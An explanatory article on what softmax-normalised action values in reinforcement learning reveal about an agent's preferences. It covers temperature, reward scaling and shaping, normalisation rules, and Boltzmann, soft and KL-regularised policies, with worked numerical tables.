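# Inferring an agent's preference from softmax-normalised action values: what the measure captures and where it misleads

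## Action values, softmax weights and the word "preference"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many such agents store an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action open to them. Researchers who want to know what an agent prefers often pass these estimates through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, and they read a large weight as a strong preference. What the weights reveal about the agent depends on what the stored numbers mean and on which of several meanings of "prefers" the researchers intend.

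### From rewards to action values

At each time step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes one of the available actions, receives a reward (a single number, which may be zero or negative) and finds itself in a new state. In the video game Pong, the state is roughly the picture on the screen, the actions move the paddle up or down, and the reward is a point won or lost. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which may name one action for each state or give each action a probability.

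The reward for a good action often comes much later. A chess player gets no reward until the game ends, so an agent that considered only the next reward would have no reason to choose one opening over another. Agents are therefore usually designed to maximise the sum of all later rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later.

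The state value, V(s), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onwards under a given policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. In theory, both are exact averages over all possible outcomes, but an agent stores only estimates of them. Here, "action value" means the estimate unless the context makes clear that the exact quantity is meant.

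An action value describes a single action, which may depart from the policy, followed by whatever the policy prescribes from the next step on. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that can repeatedly eat cake or abstain. Eating gives an immediate reward of 1, but half the time it lands the agent permanently in a bad state. The paper sets the value of that state so that the expected harm outweighs the reward by a small amount, say 0.1. Abstaining gives no reward and changes nothing. The best policy is never to eat, and its value is 0. Under that policy, the action value of eating is −0.1, which is the value of eating cake once and then abstaining for ever. An agent that ate at every opportunity would do worse, at about −0.18 if γ is 0.9.

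The action gap is the difference between the best and second-best action values in a state, which is 0.1 in the cake example. The term can also refer to the difference between the values of any other two actions, if they are specified. A related quantity, the advantage, is the value of an action minus the value of the state, Q(s,a) − V(s). If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, V(s) equals that value, so the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage.

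An agent seldom knows any of these numbers at the start. Q-learning, a standard method for finding them, begins with arbitrary values and corrects them from experience. After taking action a in state s, the agent observes the reward r and the next state s′, and computes a target:

target = r + γ × (the highest stored value among the actions in s′)

It then moves the stored Q(s,a) a fraction of the way towards the target. This fraction is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the stored value is 10, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has a stored value of 11, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the stored value from 10 to 10.09. The basic method leaves the values of the other actions in s unchanged. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) states this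 explicitly for a simplified version without states.

This procedure doesn't require a description of how the environment works. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning estimates values from sampled transitions, whereas classical dynamic programming needs to know the transition probabilities and the reward function in advance. Q-learning's target uses the highest action value in the next state, so Q-learning estimates what an action is worth to an agent that will act as well as it can afterwards, even while the learner is still trying actions at random.

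When a problem has too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table. The deep Q-network (DQN) takes the screen of an Atari game as input and outputs one value per action. Training reduces the squared difference between each output and a target of the same form as above, using a temporarily frozen copy of the network to compute the values for the next state. The softmax is typically applied to the outputs for one screen.

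### The softmax weight

For an action a in state s, the softmax weight is

exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/T),

where the sum runs over every action b in the option set, the list of actions under comparison. T is a positive number, the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the highest-valued action and a high one spreads it out.

In this example, one state has three actions, A, B and C, with values 10, 9 and 7, and T is 1. The table shows the steps of the calculation, with advantages for an agent that always takes the best action.

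| Action | Action value | Advantage | exp(value) | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 22,026 | 0.705 |
| B | 9 | −1 | 8,103 | 0.259 |
| C | 7 | −3 | 1,097 | 0.035 |

The exponentials add up to 31,226, and dividing each by this total gives the weights in the last column, which sum to slightly less than 1 because of rounding. A's weight is about 2.7 times B's and about 20 times C's. The natural logarithm of the ratio of two actions' weights, called their log-odds, equals the difference between their action values divided by T. The log-odds are 1 for A and B, and 3 for A and C. Anyone who knows the weights and the temperature can therefore recover the differences between the action values, but not the values themselves.

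Some papers multiply the values by an inverse temperature, β = 1/T, instead of dividing by T. Others leave the temperature out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

The formula was first used in reinforcement learning as a way to choose actions. An agent with a greedy policy always takes the action it currently rates highest, so it may never discover that another is better. A simple remedy is the epsilon-greedy policy, which acts greedily except for a small share, epsilon, of random actions. *Learning to Act*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, notes that these random actions are as likely to be hopeless as promising. A Boltzmann policy instead draws actions with probabilities equal to their softmax weights, so more of the exploration goes to actions with high values.

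Economists derive the same expression in a different way. In the models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys, a person adds a random term, which the analyst does not see, to the value of each option and chooses the option with the largest total. Under suitable assumptions about how the random terms vary, the probability of each choice is the softmax of the values, and the spread of the random terms acts as the temperature. The analyst can then infer what people value from their choices.

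In both of these settings the weights are choice probabilities, either because the agent draws its actions from them or because the model assumes that the person behaves as if she did. But a researcher can also compute them for an agent that chooses differently. Rehn (2021) does this openly in *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, observing that one can view the normalised values as probabilities even when the actual selection is deterministic. "Softmax weight" is the safer name because it applies whether or not the agent chooses with these probabilities.

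### Why researchers normalise

Raw action values are hard to compare by eye. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) report in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, after training on the Atari game Seaquest, the average gap between the values of the best and second-best actions was roughly 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. Nearly all of each action value therefore measured how good it was to be in that situation, whatever the agent did next. A graph of the raw values of Seaquest's 18 actions over time would tend to show lines rising and falling together, with the differences that decide the agent's move too small to see.

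Subtracting the state value from each action value removes this common component and gives the advantages. Advantages still have arbitrary units, because a designer may set the reward for a win at 1 or at 100. An advantage of −3 is enormous in one game and trivial in another, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

Softmax weights remove the common component too, because, as *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) notes, only the differences between rewards matter to an agent that chooses by softmax. They also always lie between 0 and 1, so a researcher can plot them on one axis for a whole episode, or set one state beside another. (They do not escape the choice of units entirely: multiplying every value by ten changes the weights unless the temperature changes with it, a problem that Rehn mentions in a footnote and sets aside.)

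Softmax also allows the same measure to be used for agents with action values and agents whose network only outputs a probability for each action. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) wanted to measure how much the choice of action mattered at a given moment for both types. For agents that output probabilities, they subtracted the smallest probability from the largest. For DQN agents, they first converted the action values with a softmax, then did the same subtraction. On the three-action example, their measure gives 0.705 − 0.035, or 0.67. They named it a "relative action preference function", which shows how natural it is to call this number a preference.

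### Four things "the agent prefers A" can mean

"Preference" already has other meanings in this field. In gradient-bandit algorithms, a family of simple learning methods, a preference is a learned number that goes directly into the softmax. It controls how likely the algorithm is to choose an action and need not estimate any reward. The lecture notes *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) note that adding 1000 to all the preferences doesn't change the probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, the preferences are people's, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes them as what the method sets out to model. Neither usage concerns what an agent's action values show about the agent.

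Even with those set aside, someone who reports from the values 10, 9 and 7 that the agent prefers A could be making any of four claims.

The most modest claim is that A has the higher learned value. *When Do Differences Matter?* formalises this by defining the preferred action set as every action whose value lies within a chosen margin of the best. In the example, the set contains only A with a margin of zero, A and B with a margin of 1, and every action with a margin of 3. The claim can be checked by comparing the stored values.

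Someone else may mean that the agent chooses A more often, which is a claim about behaviour. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* gives the example of a person who visits one of two bars 55% of the time. No rewards reproduce this habit in an agent that maximises its expected reward, because such an agent goes to the better bar every time. A softmax agent at T = 1 does reproduce it if the reward for the favoured bar is higher by about 0.2, the natural logarithm of 55/45. In the three-action example, a softmax agent at T = 1 takes A in about 70 of every 100 visits to the state, while a greedy agent with identical values takes it in all 100.

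"Preference" can also describe strength. "The agent strongly prefers A" usually means that A's value is higher by a large margin. Lin and colleagues use the word this way when they describe Pong. When the ball is about to get past the paddle, a well-trained agent strongly prefers the move that will meet it. When the ball is far away, they write, the agent has no preference, since one move is about as good as another. A greedy agent would still pick the action with the slightly higher value every time, so a preference can be weak in this sense and still produce perfectly consistent behaviour.

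The remaining claim, and the one most people would hear in ordinary conversation, is that the agent aims at what A brings about. A commuter who prefers the early train may want to be at her desk by nine. Being at her desk is the intended outcome, the future state or event for the sake of which she chooses the action. She also expects the train to be crowded, but that is not why she takes it. Rehn comes close to this reading when he writes that action values represent what an agent "wants to do", which he explains as what outcomes it expects to be rewarding and how effective it believes its actions are in reaching them. His example is a prisoner who badly wants to escape but gives escaping a low action value because he thinks success very unlikely. Rehn takes the prisoner's will, in the relevant sense, to be this low value, which already accounts for his chances.

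The softmax formula takes only two inputs, the action values in the option set and the temperature. Its weights can therefore show which learned value is higher and, if the temperature is stated, by how much. To show that the agent chooses A more often, a researcher also needs the agent's policy or a record of its choices. Showing that the agent aims at something requires evidence about outcomes, such as what it predicts will follow from A and whether it would still take A if that result no longer followed.

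## How offset, scale and temperature affect the weights

Adding the same amount to every action value in a state doesn't change the softmax weights, but multiplying the values does. The weights therefore depend on the size of the rewards the designer chose, even though they have no units and always add up to one. They depend just as much on the temperature, which a researcher who reads the weights as strengths of preference has to choose somehow.

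### Adding and multiplying

Within one state, the weights of two actions A and B have the same denominator. Dividing one weight by the other cancels it:

weight of A / weight of B = exp(Q(s,A)/T) / exp(Q(s,B)/T) = exp((Q(s,A) − Q(s,B))/T)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the log-odds:

log-odds of A over B = (Q(s,A) − Q(s,B))/T

The weights depend only on the gaps between action values and the temperature, so adding the same constant to every value leaves them unchanged. If the values 10, 9 and 7 become 1010, 1009 and 1007, the gaps from the highest value are still 1 and 3, and the weights at T = 1 are still 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Advantages give the same weights as action values because they subtract the same state value from each one.

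In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove that a constant shift is the only change to the action values that leaves the softmax weights the same at a fixed temperature. Suppose a possibly different amount is added to each action's value, and the weights at T = 1 don't change. For each action, the exponential of the added amount must then equal the new softmax denominator divided by the old one. Both denominators are sums over the whole option set, so this ratio is the same for every action, and the added amounts must be equal.

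The proof also applies to multiplication, because multiplying a number is the same as adding some amount to it. Multiplying 10, 9 and 7 by ten adds 90, 81 and 63, and the weights change because these amounts differ. Multiplying by a number other than one leaves the weights unchanged only when all the values in the state are equal.

A designer can cause such a change without meaning to. An action value is an expected sum of discounted rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every action value by ten if the agent's later behaviour stays the same. The table shows the effect at T = 1.

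| Rewards | Action values | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Log-odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by ten | 1, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 | 0.1 |
| Original | 10, 9, 7 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 1 |
| Multiplied by ten | 100, 90, 70 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻¹² | 10 |

A greedy agent would behave identically in all three cases. But someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the agent hardly cares which action it takes, and someone who saw only the last might conclude that it is nearly certain.

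### Changes to the rewards that leave the weights alone

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn, such as a reward for getting closer to a goal it would otherwise take a long time to find. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how promising the state looks. Every move from s to a next state s′ then earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

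Suppose the current state has a potential of 4, action A leads to a state with a potential of 6, action C leads to one with a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Taking A earns an immediate extra reward of 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, and taking C earns 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4. Later extra rewards cancel this difference. From any state onwards, they add up to minus that state's potential, because every later potential is added once and subtracted once in the discounted sum. After A, they are therefore worth −6, or −5.4 after one step of discounting, so A's value changes by 1.4 − 5.4 = −4. After C, they add up to zero, so C's value also changes by −4. The values 10, 9 and 7 become 6, 5 and 3, and the weights stay the same because every value falls by the same amount.

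Skalse and colleagues state the general rule that shaping turns Q(s,a) into Q(s,a) − Φ(s) for every action a. This rule applies to exact values, but two agents trained separately, one with shaping and one without, will make different estimation errors, so their weights will agree only approximately.

Moving reward between the possible results of one action also leaves the weights unchanged, as long as the average reward stays the same. An action that always gives a reward of 5 has the same action value as one that gives 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, provided the two results are followed by equally good prospects. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution. They show that, at a known temperature, the softmax weights of the optimal action values determine the reward function up to shaping and S′-redistribution, so no other change to the rewards leaves the weights the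 same in every state. Multiplying the rewards therefore changes the weights in at least one state, except in special cases.

Multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change how they rank policies, where a policy ranks higher if it would earn more discounted reward on average. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A researcher who fixed T at 1 could therefore report a weight of 0.705 for one agent's best action and 0.99995 for another's, even though the two agents' rewards differ only by a factor of ten and they rank all policies the same way.

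(These results assume the usual discounting, by a constant factor per step. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend the analysis to softmax agents that discount in other ways, as people seem to, and find that behaviour can leave even the optimal policy undetermined.)

### A bonus for every step

How the task ends determines whether adding the same bonus to every reward adds the same constant to every action value.

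In a task that never ends, a bonus of 1 per step with γ = 0.9 adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the value of every action. The values 10, 9 and 7 become 20, 19 and 17, and the weights stay the same. The bonus is a form of shaping with a potential of −10 in every state, since 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1.

Many tasks end, and the bonus stops when they do. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in a terminal state, which rules out a potential of −10 everywhere. Suppose action A wins the game at once, while B and C each prolong it to ten steps, counting the present one. A collects one bonus, worth 1, while B and C each collect ten, worth about 6.51 after discounting. The values are now 11, 15.51 and 13.51, and the weights at T = 1 are 0.010, 0.872 and 0.118, so A has gone from clear favourite to last.

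The weights correctly favour B here, because the bonus gives the agent a reason to avoid winning. A greedy agent would also switch from A to B. A penalty for every step, which designers often use to make an agent hurry, has the opposite effect and widens A's lead. If the game always lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does, a bonus or penalty per step again leaves the weights unchanged.

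### What the temperature does

The temperature T enters the formula only as a divisor of the action values, so doubling T has the same effect on the weights as halving every value. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a softmax model of decision-making, in which a sensitivity parameter equal to 1/T measures how closely someone's choices follow expected utility maximisation. Multiplying every utility by *a* and dividing the sensitivity by *a* leaves every choice probability unchanged. An observer who sees only the probabilities therefore can't separate the scale of the utilities from the sensitivity.

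The next table keeps the values at 10, 9 and 7 and lowers the temperature.

| Temperature | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Log-odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | close to 0 |
| 10 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 | 0.1 |
| 4.3 | 0.437 | 0.346 | 0.217 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.480 | 0.344 | 0.176 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 2 |
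| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻¹² | 10 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the action with the highest value, or is split equally if several actions tie for highest. The weights rank the actions in the same order at every temperature.

As T drops, A's weight keeps rising and C's keeps falling, but B's rises and then falls. Helzner gives the rule that an option gains weight for as long as its value is above the average value of all the options, weighted by their current weights. At a very high temperature this is the ordinary average, 8.67, and B's value of 9 is above it. As T drops, A counts for more and the average climbs. It reaches 9 when T is about 4.3, and below that temperature B loses weight.

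This can mislead anyone who follows a single option over time. Suppose an untrained agent's action values start near zero and grow to 10, 9 and 7 during training, always in those proportions. A researcher who computes weights at T = 1 throughout would see B's weight rise from 0.333 to 0.346 and then fall to 0.259, as if the agent's preference for B had strengthened and then weakened. But B was second best the whole time, and its value relative to A's never changed. The log-odds of A over B rise steadily from 0 to 1 over the same period. They depend only on the values of those two actions and the temperature, so they are usually better to plot.

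### Ways to fix the scale

A researcher can sometimes estimate the temperature T by fitting it to a record of the agent's choices. Without such a record, the researcher has to choose T, and leaving it out of the formula is the same as choosing T = 1.

Many papers divide the values by some measure of their size before applying a softmax. Dividing the values by a number and using T = 1 is the same as setting T to that number, so these methods are rules for choosing the temperature. The rules differ in whether the temperature stays the same from state to state.

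A second state, with three actions valued at 4, 3.9 and 3.7, makes the differences visible. The actions rank in the same order as in the first state, but every gap is a tenth as large, so the choice matters less. The table gives the weights in both states under five rules, each followed by a softmax at T = 1. The global rule needs a data set, which here contains each of the six state-action pairs equally often.

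| Rule | Weights for 10, 9, 7 | Weights for 4, 3.9, 3.7 | Change if all rewards are ten times larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 0.378, 0.342, 0.280 | Yes |
| One global scale | 0.737, 0.238, 0.025 | 0.384, 0.343, 0.274 | No |
| Range within the state | 0.480, 0.344, 0.176 | 0.480, 0.344, 0.176 | No |
| Standard deviation within the state | 0.650, 0.291, 0.059 | 0.650, 0.291, 0.059 | No |
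| Ranks within the state | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | No |

With a fixed temperature T, log-odds of 1 correspond to a gap of T units of discounted reward. Researchers can therefore compare weights between states, between moments in one episode, and between agents that learned from the same rewards with the same discount factor. But a temperature that suits one task can be useless in another. At T = 1, Wang and colleagues' average gap of about 0.04 in Seaquest gives log-odds of 0.04. If the game had only two actions, their weights would be 0.51 and 0.49, and the agent would appear almost indifferent even if one action were reliably better. (Short time steps can also make gaps small.) At T = 0.01, the same gap would give weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Which temperature is appropriate depends on how large a gap should count as a strong preference in Seaquest.

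In *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, Xu and Ji (2026) use the data to set the temperature once for the whole value function. They want to estimate a human player's ability from the moves she makes in an interactive task. They assume that all players share one set of action values, Q(s,a), which a neural network can represent, and differ only in how consistently they choose the better actions. Each player's inverse temperature, β, measures this consistency.

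The difficulty is the one that Helzner describes. Doubling all the values and halving everyone's β would predict exactly the same moves, so the data cannot determine both. Xu and Ji remove the ambiguity in four steps:

1. In each state, they subtract the average value of the actions. The values 10, 9 and 7 become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and the values 4, 3.9 and 3.7 become 0.13, 0.03 and −0.17.
2. They take the centred value of every move in the data, square it, average the squares over all players and moves, and take the square root. This gives a single number, the root mean square. In the example it is 0.886.
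3. They divide all the centred values by this number. The gap between the best and second-best actions becomes 1.13 in the first state and 0.113 in the second.
4. They multiply the results by the player's β and apply a softmax. The table uses β = 1.

If every reward becomes ten times larger, so do the centred values and the root mean square, and the division cancels the change. The gap in the first state is still ten times the gap in the second. The model depends on this ratio because a large gap makes a decision easy. Even an inconsistent player will usually get an easy decision right, so a mistake there lowers her ability estimate considerably. On one of the peg-solitaire boards that Xu and Ji simulated, moves 3 to 8 had the most influence on the ability estimates of the weakest players, because mistakes at that stage often made the puzzle unsolvable.

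The authors tested the whole model rather than the normalisation alone, so the case for the normalisation rests on its algebra. They simulated 200 players with known abilities on four peg-solitaire boards and compared the errors with those of an older model by LaMar, which computes a separate table of action values for each level of ability. The typical error in the logarithm of β fell from 0.542 to 0.368 on the smallest board and from 0.403 to 0.099 on the board with the most states. The two models differ in several other ways, so this improvement is weak evidence for the normalisation itself. In logs from a science game for students, the estimated β correlated at 0.58 with the total reward in an episode. This result is encouraging but is not independent confirmation, because the method uses rewards to learn the action values, and the authors kept mostly the steps at which the total reward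 changed noticeably.

A global scale has the drawback that it depends on how often each state appears in the data. Suppose the second state appeared nine times as often as the first. The root mean square would fall from 0.886 to 0.412, because most of the data would now come from the state where the choice of action matters little. The weight of the best action in the first state would rise from 0.737 to 0.918, even though no action value had changed. Researchers can compare weights under this rule within one data set, but to compare them with weights from another, they need to keep the scale from the first.

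A researcher can scale the values by their range within each state, subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The best action then always scores 1 and the worst 0. The values 10, 9 and 7 become 1, 0.667 and 0, and so do 4, 3.9 and 3.7. The resulting weights are the same as those from the original values with T set to the range, which is 3 in the first state and 0.3 in the second.

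Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Move?*, use this normalisation to train game-playing models. They try each available action four times from a saved moment in a game. After each try, a fixed policy plays on, for up to ten decisions including the first. They average each action's gains in score, rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1, and use them as training rewards without a softmax. If the averages are all equal, every action gets a reward of 0.

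Rescaling is attractive for training because the best action earns the same reward in every situation, whether the score moves by 4 points or by 4,000. The models improved by 13 to 29 percentage points on the paper's measure of progress across 34 games, though that result doesn't isolate the effect of the rescaling. The method fails as a measure of how strongly an agent prefers an action because it discards the size of the gap between action values.

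In a state with two options, the better one always scores 1 and the worse one 0, so at T = 1 the weights are e/(e + 1) and 1/(e + 1), or 0.731 and 0.269. These weights are the same whether the gap between the two values is a thousand units or a thousandth of a unit. If the values are equal, both options score 0 and the weights jump to 0.5 each. A tiny estimation error that breaks a tie therefore produces what looks like a definite preference.

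At T = 1, the best action's weight is e (about 2.7) times the worst action's, however many actions there are, unless they all tie. In a state with 18 actions, as in Seaquest, the best action's weight therefore can't exceed 0.138, even if the other 17 all lead to immediate defeat. One terrible option can also hide a difference between good ones. If C's value falls from 7 to −90, the range grows from 3 to 100, and the log-odds of A over B shrink from 0.33 to 0.01. The agent now appears almost indifferent between A and B, although their values haven't changed.

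Rescaling does make an action's position between the worst and best available actions comparable across states. B is two-thirds of the way from the worst to the best in both states. It is reasonable to want to know this, but the rescaled values already show it, and the softmax only makes them look like probabilities.

Dividing the action values in a state by their standard deviation sets the temperature T to the typical spread of those values instead of their full range. For values of 10, 9 and 7, the standard deviation is 1.25. When there are many options, a single terrible one raises the standard deviation less than it raises the range. With 17 equally good actions and one that is worse by 100, the range is 100 and the standard deviation is about 23. With this scaling, the weights show how far an action stands out from the alternatives, relative to how much the alternatives vary.

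Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap. With two options, the standard deviation is always half the gap, so the normalised gap is 2 and the weights are 0.881 and 0.119. A statistics package that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n gives weights of 0.804 and 0.196. The preference looks stronger than under range normalisation only because the divisor is smaller.

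The researcher can also replace the values with their ranks, so that the best of three actions scores 3, the next 2 and the worst 1. Unlike the other rules, this is not equivalent to choosing a temperature, because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between values. The weights then stay the same under any change to the original values that keeps the actions in order, including uneven stretching. Using ranks makes sense if the researcher trusts the agent's ordering of the actions but not the values themselves.

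However, these weights reflect only the order of the actions. At T = 1, any three actions without ties get 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and any two get 0.731 and 0.269. Readers will naturally take 0.665 as a degree of preference, but it only means that the action ranked first of three. Listing the actions in order would be less misleading.

A fixed temperature and a global scale are the options worth considering for measuring how strong a preference is. Either lets a researcher find the moments in an episode when the agent's choice matters most. Normalising within each state makes this impossible because it removes the differences in strength between states.

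### In what sense the weights are independent of scale

The softmax weights depend on the action values only through Q(s,a)/T, so if a designer multiplies all the rewards by ten and the researcher also multiplies T by ten, the weights stay the same. They are independent of scale in the sense that they depend on the gaps between action values relative to the temperature, not on the size of either alone. Normalising by a global scale makes this adjustment automatically, but using a fixed temperature of 1 instead does not.

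Some conclusions about a single agent hold at any temperature and for any positive rescaling of the rewards. The weights always have the same order as the action values. The ratio of two log-odds also stays the same, so a researcher can compare the strengths of the agent's preferences without fixing the units. In the running example, the log-odds of A over C are always three times the log-odds of A over B. If the researcher uses one temperature for all states, she can also say that the agent's preference for its best action over the second best is ten times stronger in the first state than in the second.

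Action values can't be compared between two agents, because nothing in one agent's preferences fixes a unit that it shares with the other. The same problem arises in expected utility theory, where a person's preferences among gambles determine her utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Skalse and colleagues show that it also applies to reward functions. Even if we know all of an agent's preferences among gambles over possible histories, we can multiply its rewards by any positive number without contradicting those preferences.

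Even when an agent really chooses by softmax, we can't infer the size of the gaps between its action values from how often it errs. The error rate depends on the gaps divided by the temperature, so an agent that rarely errs may have large gaps, or small gaps and a low temperature.

Comparing two agents therefore requires a convention. If both learned from the same reward function with the same discount factor, the reward itself can serve as the unit. Xu and Ji assume that all players have the same action values, so that only consistency varies. Helzner gives the best possible consequence a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. This puts decision-makers on one scale as long as they face the same consequences, so Helzner compares sensitivities only within one experimental design. Each convention makes an assumption that cannot be checked from the weights, such as that winning matters equally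 to both agents.

Whether the researcher uses a fixed temperature or rescales each agent's values can change which agent has the stronger measured preference. Suppose that, in some state, agent X's best action is worth 1 unit more than its second best, and agent Y's is worth 2 units more. Across all the states they encounter, the root mean square of the centred values is 0.5 for X and 4 for Y. With a fixed temperature of 1, the log-odds of the best action over the second best are 1 for X and 2 for Y, so Y has the stronger preference. If the researcher divides each agent's values by its own root mean square, the log-odds become 2 for X and 0.5 for Y, so X has the stronger preference. The fixed temperature compares how much reward each agent has at stake in this state, while rescaling compares how large those stakes are relative to what is usual for each agent.

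## When the weights match the agent's choices, and how the list of options changes them

A softmax weight of 0.705 for action A means the agent takes A on about 70 of every 100 visits only if it draws its actions by softmax, with the same temperature and list of actions that the researcher used. Many agents choose in other ways. The table shows how often agents with action values of 10, 9 and 7 take each action under different choice rules.

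| Choice rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon = 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Boltzmann, T = 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Tied to a reference policy of 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, with T = 1 | 0.250 | 0.737 | 0.012 |

### Greedy and epsilon-greedy agents

A greedy agent always takes A. An epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon at 0.01 takes A on 99% of visits and otherwise picks one of the three actions at random. A third of the random picks also land on A, so A's total is about 99.3%. (Definitions vary slightly. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the random pick excludes the best action, which makes the total exactly 99%.)

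These frequencies don't depend on the gaps between the action values. The epsilon-greedy agent takes B and C equally often, although B's weight is about seven times C's. In the state with values 4, 3.9 and 3.7, the agent again takes the best action 99.3% of the time, although that action's weight at T = 1 is only 0.378.

Changing the temperature doesn't solve the problem. At T = 0.2, A's weight is correct at 0.993, but B gets almost all of the remainder and C gets about three in ten million. For greedy and epsilon-greedy agents, the weights describe the stored values, so a researcher who wants to predict the agent's choices should use the choice rule instead.

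### Agents that draw their actions by softmax

For a Boltzmann policy, the weights are the choice probabilities by construction, as long as the researcher uses the agent's own temperature. If the agent samples at T = 0.5 and the researcher assumes T = 1, the researcher will predict that the agent chooses A on 71% of visits, when it actually does so on 88%.

The softmax weights can match a Boltzmann agent's choice probabilities even when the action values behind them overestimate its future reward. This happens because ordinary Q-learning calculates those values as if the agent will take the best action at every later step, but a Boltzmann agent sometimes takes worse ones.

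Soft Q-learning, or entropy-regularised Q-learning, removes this mismatch by making the policy's randomness, measured by its entropy, part of the goal. The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a) ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. A soft agent maximises the sum over all steps of its reward plus T times its policy's entropy, and its soft action values include the entropy bonuses it expects later.

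The best policy for this goal is the softmax of the soft action values at temperature T. Suppose T is 1 and the soft action values are 10 for action A and 9 and 7 for the other two actions. Always taking A yields 10 with no entropy. Sampling actions according to the softmax weights yields 9.64 on average plus an entropy of 0.71, for a total of 10.35, and no other policy does better. This total equals T ln Σ exp(Q/T), the soft state value.

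Soft and ordinary action values can rank actions differently. Suppose action X ends a game with a reward of 10, while Y leads to a state with three actions that each end it with a reward of 9.5. Without discounting, the ordinary values are 10 and 9.5. At T = 1, Y's soft value is 9.5 + ln 3, or about 10.6, because the agent can choose evenly among the three equally good actions. A soft agent takes Y about 65% of the time, but the softmax of the ordinary values gives Y a weight of about 38%.

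A researcher therefore has to know which kind of value the network stores, and which network and current temperature the agent uses to choose actions. In *Soft Q Network*, Liu, Liu and Gu (2020) replace the DQN's greedy choice with a softmax of its outputs, so the agent needs no separate policy network. Their algorithm adjusts the temperature throughout training to hold the entropy near a target, so weights computed at T = 1 may never match the agent's choices. It also trains two value networks but uses only one to choose actions, and in one variant the choice depends on a slowly updated copy of that network.

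### Policies tied to a reference

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often penalise it for departing from a reference policy, typically an earlier version of the model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives the penalty as a temperature T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)), where π(a) and π_ref(a) are the probabilities of action a under the trained model and the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree.

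The best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

π_ref(a) × exp(Q(s,a)/T),

where Q(s,a) includes later penalties but not the one for the current action. If the reference gives every action the same probability, it cancels and leaves the ordinary softmax. Otherwise, the log-odds have an extra term:

log-odds of A over B = ln(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (Q(s,A) − Q(s,B))/T

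If two actions have equal values and the reference policy takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the trained policy does too. Someone who read these probabilities as softmax weights would report a strong preference, even though the values are equal. The agent would take the second action more often than the first only if its value were higher by more than T × ln 9, or about 2.2T.

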